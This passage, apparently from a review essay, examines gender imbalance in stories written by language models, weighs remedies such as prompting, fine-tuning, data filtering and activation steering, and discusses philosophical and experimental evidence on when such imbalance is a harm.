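The explanation method worked best for Claude, but worse than the plain instruction for the other two models. With GPT-4 Turbo, it left women in the majority in 68% of the occupational groups and men in none. Each percentage is based on 25 groups, so Claude's lead over the plain instruction amounts to only five groups. The final prompt also asked for balance between women and men within each ethnicity, which the plain instruction did not, so even Claude's improvement may have nothing to do with the explanations. Giving a model an explanation written for a different occupation would show whether the content matters.

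With the starting prompt, all three models were already close to balance, and women made up 51.5% of characters overall. Between 32% and 44% of the models' batches split exactly 12 to 12, compared with the 16% expected if each character's gender were an independent coin toss. The models probably balanced each batch as they wrote it, since every new story depends on the earlier ones in the same answer.

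That limits what the study shows about ordinary use, because most people ask for one story at a time, and a story about one person can't balance women and men. A user could pick the gender by coin toss and state it in the prompt, which ensures balance over many stories, but the model may describe women and men differently once the prompt names their gender. Asking for gender-neutral wording avoids the choice, but it can hide the imbalance among characters who are still given a gender.

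Dimgba and colleagues found no loss of quality, with top average ratings for coherence and for following the prompt. But they did the rating themselves, and most stories in a batch of 24 were one to three sentences long. They counted only women and men, so the results don't show whether an instruction to balance the genders makes non-binary characters less common.

The explanation method did change how Claude described characters of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, from words such as "explained" and "patient" to words such as "optimized" and "led". The paper's main analysis doesn't include the same comparison for women and men. A prompt aimed at descriptions might work better than one aimed at numbers, but there is little evidence so far, and Lucy and Bamman got mixed results when they selected prompts by their verbs.

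### Fine-tuning and changes to the training text

Developers could also fine-tune a model on stories chosen to counter stereotypes. The OLMo 7B results suggest this could be difficult, although they come from ordinary fine-tuning that didn't have this aim. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each job was from an even split of women and men. The average distance fell from 35 percentage points in the base model to 21 after fine-tuning, then rose to 25 after preference training.

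Those averages combine opposite changes. In architecture and engineering, the distance fell from 38 points to 1, then rose to 20 as women became the majority. In administrative support, it grew at every stage, from 12 to 24 to 31. Adding women to every job reduces the imbalance in jobs that leaned male but increases it in the others. A developer who wants balance within each job would need examples that add women to some jobs and men to others.

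Thaler and colleagues did not compare the traits or actions of the women and men, so their study can't show whether fine-tuning changed the descriptions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* concludes that effective remedies have to start in pretraining. Its evidence supports a weaker claim, because the study tested models after ordinary alignment training and did not fine-tune any specifically to remove gender stereotypes.

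Filtering the pretraining text has side effects too. Leaving out Reddit improved the gender scores but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two sets of sentence pairs. Removing any of the tested sources, including Reddit, raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance on one set and about religion on the other. Filtering is also expensive, because each attempt requires training a new model from the start.

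### Steering the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, without retraining it. In a common version, researchers run pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences through the model and use the differences between their activations to find a direction, called a steering vector. They then add a multiple of this vector to the activations during generation. A larger multiple has a stronger effect, but one that is too large can damage the text.

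*Dialz* (2025) presents a software toolkit for this method. It built a gender vector from 242 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 prompts designed to elicit gender stereotypes. Steering reduced stereotyped output more than prompting alone, for gender as well as for race and religion. Prompts designed to elicit stereotypes leave a lot of room for improvement, so the effect on an ordinary request for a story could be much smaller.

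*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) tested whether a gender vector works on other tasks. In one, the model filled a gap in a sentence with one of three pronouns. In another, it guessed the job of a named person in an industry such as technology or healthcare. These tasks relate more to who appears in a story than to how the story describes them.

Steering can also reduce the average gender gap across jobs while widening the gap for individual jobs. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods often do this when models make decisions that involve gender and occupation. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so studies of steering should also report the result for each job.

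None of these three steering tests compares the traits and actions that a model gives women and men in stories. Researchers could make this comparison for any of the remedies by applying Mickel and colleagues' method to texts written with and without the remedy. If the share of women changes but the words that distinguish women from men stay as far apart as before, the remedy has changed only who appears in the texts.

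## When a difference in the text is a harm

Developers can change how many women a model writes about, but the change is only worth making if the original imbalance harms someone. Measuring the imbalance isn't enough to determine whether it does. If a model makes 90% of the nurses in its stories women, readers who accept that figure could still disagree about whether it reflects a stereotype, a fair picture of the profession, or a harmless habit.

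### What a claim of harm needs

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. Many assumed, without explaining, which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Others gave one harm as their motivation and then measured something else. Thirty papers cited the unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The usual argument was that stereotyped text could lead to unfair screening of résumés, but the unfair screening was often hypothetical.

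"The model is biased because 90% of its nurses are women" has the same gaps. The harm could fall on men, whom the stories mostly leave out of nursing. It could fall on women, if the stories associate them with a job that has less authority than a doctor's, or on non-binary people, who may not appear at all. Each claim needs different evidence. The claim about authority depends on the gender of the doctors as much as that of the nurses. If at least 80% of the doctors are women too, as Spillner found for GPT-3.5, the stories don't rank women below men in the hospital.

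Practitioners who measure representational harms also find that a number isn't enough. In *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms*, nine of the 12 practitioners said that measuring these harms takes more or different information than measuring harms such as privacy violations.

### A wrong in itself

Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as "harmful in their own right". Everyday insults are a good argument for this, because an insult wrongs its target even if nobody who hears it believes it. Blodgett and colleagues add that language is one of the ways societies label and rank groups. On this view, a demeaning text is part of that ranking whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

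Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, propose judging such text by whether its portrayal of a group lowers that group's standing, which is a different question from whether the portrayal is accurate. They take this standard from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that a just society lets all its adult members interact as peers. That requires that people have enough material resources and that established cultural norms don't systematically devalue some kinds of people.

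One story about a capable female nurse does not lower anyone's standing. The 90% share of female nurses is harmful only as part of a larger pattern, such as stories in which female nurses always take orders from male doctors. The scarcity of male nurses in the stories is less clearly harmful, although someone could argue that it makes men who do the job seem odd.

The standard has no threshold. Fraser wrote that no metric can calculate it, and Engelmann and Susser conclude that people have to settle such questions in public debate. They may be right, but that is little help to a developer who has to choose between 90% and 70% this month.

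### Harm only through effects

Shelby and colleagues define harms from algorithmic systems as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from using them in the world. A stricter position counts a portrayal as harmful only if it changes what readers believe or do. Its advantage is that it makes claims of harm testable. Generated text describes women and men differently in hundreds of ways, most of them probably trivial, and every remedy has drawbacks. Evidence of effects on readers would show which differences are worth correcting.

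On this view, the 90% share is harmful if it has effects such as making boys who read the stories lose interest in nursing, or making patients mistake female doctors for nurses more often, and harmless otherwise.

Stories can have a large total effect even if their effect on each reader is too small for an experiment to detect. If they put one boy in 1,000 off nursing, a study of 1,000 boys would almost certainly miss it, but among ten million boys there would be 10,000 fewer potential nurses. A study that finds no effect is therefore good evidence only against a large effect per reader.

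### Text that mirrors the world

If women are about 90% of nurses both in the stories and in the country where they are set, the stories give readers an accurate impression of the profession's gender balance. A model that made half of its nurses men would give a false impression, and its developer would have decided which facts to correct for the public. These points are serious, and if accuracy is the standard, the share of women among the stories' nurses is not a harm.

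Anyone who accepts the standard has to apply it evenly, though. It also counts against newer models that make nearly all lawyers women.

Engelmann and Susser object that accurate portrayals can still keep a group at a disadvantage. They cite Safiya Noble's 2013 analysis of image searches, in which "doctors" returned mostly images of men and "nurses" mostly images of women. The results roughly matched the US workforce, but arguably strengthened an association between women and lower-status work. Engelmann and Susser see a case for less accurate results here, but accept that there are reasonable arguments against this, including a possible loss of reliability and trust.

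Their other objections are that nobody has clear authority to decide what represents a group accurately, and that groups change and disagree among themselves. These objections are weak when applied to the share of nurses who are women, which a labour survey can count. They are much stronger when applied to descriptions, because no survey can establish how warm a fictional female nurse should be. A model that makes the women caring and the men analytical therefore can't be defended as accurate, even if making 90% of the nurses women can be.

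### Differences worth keeping

Treating everyone alike can produce errors. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US compulsory draft, which applies to men but not women. A model that ignores gender will get this wrong. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks the paper reviewed treated any difference between groups as a fault.

They divide tests into three kinds, and the nurse can appear in all of them:

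- **Descriptive** tests ask about facts. To "Are women overrepresented among nurses?", the model should answer yes.
- **Normative** tests ask about values. "Should hospitals try harder to recruit male nurses?" has no correct answer until the researcher states which values the test assumes.
- **Correlation** tests leave open whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. "Write a story about a nurse" belongs here, and so do Sheng and colleagues' openings.

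On this account, the 90% share is neither right nor wrong until someone decides what the story is for.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions for the first two kinds. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them the same. If a model correctly distinguishes A times in the first half and wrongly distinguishes W times in the second, its scores are

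difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always answers that two groups differ, and picks the right group whenever they do, scores 1 on the first measure but 0.5 on the second. A model that never answers that they differ scores 0 on the first. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of these measures.

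Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. An instruction meant to balance the gender of nurses in a story could therefore make the same model less accurate about the gender of nurses in the real world.

The models may still be able to recognise such differences. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a situation called for treating the groups differently before answering. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Neither study's main scores separate gender from race and other attributes,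 so the results may not hold for gender alone.

For stories, Wang and colleagues suggest giving users a choice. Google Translate does this by translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". A story tool could likewise ask about the nurse's gender. That would work for a main character, but answering the same question for every other character would soon become tedious.

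### People who write with a biased model

Experiments can test whether stereotyped text affects people. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people wrote 2,865 short stories on their phones. Each story had a set opening, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". For 340 of the participants, a language model suggested up to three next words at a time. In each story, its suggestions either followed a stereotype or went against it.

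The table shows women's share of the characters who had a gender, calculated from the published ratios.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference. Counter-stereotyped ones significantly increased the number of women or reduced the number of men in all three cases, but men were still the majority. This doesn't show that stereotyped suggestions are harmless. People already wrote mostly about men without suggestions, so stereotyped ones could not increase the imbalance much, and only 74 people wrote without suggestions.

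The experiment also complicates the argument from accuracy. Women were 26.3% of US detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested women at that rate, only 17.7% of the detectives in the finished stories would be women, because writers reject those suggestions more often. To reach 26.3%, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. Both estimates assume a straight line between the two extremes the experiment tested.

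*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports a larger effect from a biased model. Participants wrote essays recommending an occupation for a person in a biography. The recommendation matched the stereotype for the person's gender in 71.4% of essays written with a biased model, 45.0% in the control group and 39.0% with a neutral model. With the neutral model, participants recommended stereotypically male jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women, which the researchers call a default male bias. Someone who cares only about equal treatment would see almost nothing wrong with those two rates, so whether they count as a harm depends on the standard used.

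Both experiments measured what people wrote with the model's help. A writer may accept "he" because it saves typing, or follow a suggestion about a job, without changing their beliefs. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) showed more than 1,200 people stereotyped and counter-stereotyped statements in the style of social media posts, then measured their implicit and explicit gender bias. Researchers could adapt this design to test the effect on beliefs, using generated stories in place of the statements.

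Readers may also be more guarded when they know the source. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), researchers told some participants that the statements they read might come from AI, and interpreted the responses as a possible sign of distrust.

### Evidence from image searches

The best-known experiments on beliefs used Google searches, not generated text. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 people in the US look up occupations in either Google Images or Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. Searching for images led to stronger gender associations than searching for text, and the text group did not differ significantly from the control group.

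A news item about a profession can easily leave gender out, while a story about a nurse usually contains "she" or "he" many times. The result therefore doesn't show whether stories are harmful or harmless.

In a second experiment, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had 459 people search for images and estimate the average age of workers in each occupation. People who had chosen a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than people who had chosen a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, however, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a gap of only 2.39 years. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction is clear.

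Participants also chose the pictures themselves, so someone who already thought of an occupation as young may have picked a young woman. The control group partly addresses this. Control participants gave estimates 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as female, and the gap was 0.84 years wider among those who searched for images, so 0.84 years is the better estimate of what the searches added.

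The paper's abstract says that the searches also amplified bias in hiring preferences, but the main hiring result is weaker. Control participants preferred older hires for occupations that people associate with men, and this correlation doesn't show that seeing the images changed anyone's preference.

### Age in ChatGPT's résumés

The same paper includes a test of generated text, which had no human readers. In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using female and male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience than those with male names.

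In another condition, the prompt gave no name and the model chose the applicant's gender. The women were again younger, by 1.3 years. This is the condition relevant to prompts that don't specify gender, although its prompt did ask the model to include one.

Unlike the nurse example, these résumés seem inaccurate. US census data show no clear difference in age between women and men in the workforce. The data don't give age by gender within each occupation, though, so the comparison is only approximate.

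GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. If the published coefficients are points per year, being 1.6 years younger lowers a score by about 0.06 points, and an extra 20 years raises a man's score by about 0.8 points more than a woman's. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Such small differences could still change who ranks first, but the study didn't test whether they would change whom an employer hires.

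### Children

Many people would expect stereotypes to matter most in children's stories, but the evidence there is indirect. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research which found that whether children's reading contains stereotypes affects their attitudes and their view of their own potential. That research covered children's reading in general and didn't test generated stories. Solène Delecourt, a co-author of both Google studies, suggests in an article by Dylan Walsh for UC Berkeley that children may absorb biased ideas about occupations from online images. This is conjecture, since the participants in her experiments were adults.

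Only adults judged Muthukumarana and colleagues' bedtime stories, so the study doesn't show whether such stories affect children's views. A direct test would randomly assign families to several weeks of generated stories in which either 90% or 50% of the nurses are women. Researchers would then ask the children who they think can be a nurse and whether they would like to be one, and ask again some months later.
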